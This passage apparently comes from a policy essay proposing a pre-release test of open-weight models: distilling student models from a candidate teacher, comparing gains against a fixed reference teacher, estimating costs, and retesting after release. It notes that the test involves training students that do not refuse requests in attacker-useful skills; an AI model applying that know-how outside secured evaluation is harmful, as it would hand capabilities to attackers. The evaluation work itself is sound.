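Two comparisons follow from the results. If S(T) is the average score of students trained on teacher T,

gain from this release = S(candidate) − S(best existing teacher)

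total gain = S(candidate) − S(reference teacher)

where the reference teacher is an old open model that stays the same from year to year. Suppose students of the reference teacher score 20% on a set of tasks, and three successive releases raise the best students' score to 24%, 28% and 32%. Each release adds only four points, but the total gain after the third is 12. A developer could set a limit for each number.

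Comparison with the reference teacher shows the total, but that teacher is not a pre-AI baseline, because its students already have whatever abilities it gave them. The assessor should therefore also apply ordinary thresholds to the students, including Meta's check with ten attempts per challenge. A developer may find that the candidate's students cross a threshold that neither the candidate nor the older students cross.

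These steps cover only abilities that can be transferred through text. Because the candidate's weights will be public, the assessor should repeat part of the test with on-policy distillation. A separate test could measure how much the candidate helps as a researcher. The assessor would give the candidate and the best existing open model the same chips, time and harness, have each train a small base model, and compare the results. This test would also cover the category that OpenAI left out of its gpt-oss study.

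### What the test would cost

An assessor could test three 8B base models with two teachers and two kinds of training data, reasoning traces and agent trajectories. Five runs of each combination would mean training 60 students. The table uses $2 per GPU hour, Hugging Face's speed for generating R1 traces, and the 160 GPU hours that each 8B student took in the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
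|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 2 teachers × 100,000 traces ÷ 25 per hour × $2 | $16,000 |
| Agent trajectories | 2 teachers × 10,000 trajectories × 1 hour × $2 | $40,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 60 students × 160 hours × $2 | $19,200 |
| Total | | $75,200 |

One GPU hour per trajectory is a guess, and a very large teacher would produce text more slowly than R1. The total also leaves out staff, the preliminary round, on-policy distillation and the testing itself, which can be expensive if experts must grade the answers. Even at ten times the price, the test would cost less than the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for one attacker. The test would be a small expense for Meta but a serious one for a university.

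Five runs would reveal only fairly large differences. If scores typically vary by 3 points between identical runs, the assessor could reliably detect a gap of roughly 3.7 points between two teachers for a single base model. Combining all three base models gives 15 runs per teacher and lowers the detectable gap to about 2.1 points, if the teachers' effects are similar across the base models.

### What it would miss

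A student model may score poorly only because the assessor used a poor training recipe, such as one with the weaker question sources in the OpenThoughts experiments. Other developers will have years to try better questions, larger base models and mixtures of teachers. The test therefore gives a minimum for what the candidate model can teach, and a low score can't prove that the candidate is safe to publish.

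Running the test is itself risky, because the assessor would be training student models that don't refuse requests in skills that might help an attacker. It would need to keep the models and traces secure, and use substitute tasks where possible. Publishing the full results could also show attackers which teacher and recipe work best, so the assessor could report the overall gains publicly and give the details to a government testing body.

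If a base model's pretraining data already includes traces from the existing teacher, students trained from it will gain less from more of those traces, which could make the candidate look better than it is. Using base models from several developers would reduce this error but not remove it, because few developers publish their pretraining data.

### Testing again after release

A released model can become a more important teacher when someone finds a better distillation recipe or publishes a large set of its traces. Developers could repeat the test at fixed intervals, or when a student model trained by outsiders does much better than those in the original assessment. A repeat test would also show whether the model still adds anything beyond any better teachers released since.

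Finding those outside students would be hard. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, but these can connect a student only to its base model, not to a teacher whose text it learned from. They also note that testing thousands of models is very expensive. Model cards that named the main teachers would help, as would a public list of large trace datasets. Testers could then focus on students that are both capable and popular.

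A bad result after publication would come too late for the developer to recall the weights, but it could still prompt other action. Zhipu and Concordia AI advise that if an open model later proves unacceptably dangerous, the response has to move to the wider ecosystem. Software companies could look for flaws that the students can exploit, and hosting sites could remove the most dangerous traces and students. The developer could also delay its next release.

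Staged release would provide some of this information earlier. Thinking Machines suggests starting with monitored access, then letting vetted researchers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Zhipu did something similar with GLM-5.3, which outside security partners tested before the company published the weights. Outside researchers could train student models during such a period, before the developer decides whether to publish.

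Individual developers would have little reason to use the same reference teacher or to report results that make their models look worse. A government institute or an industry body could choose the reference, run the same test on each major open release and keep a running total. That would require agreement between countries, or at least between testers in the United States and China. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Other developers and governments could use a common test to see how much that model had added to the total, though the test would not stop the company from publishing it.
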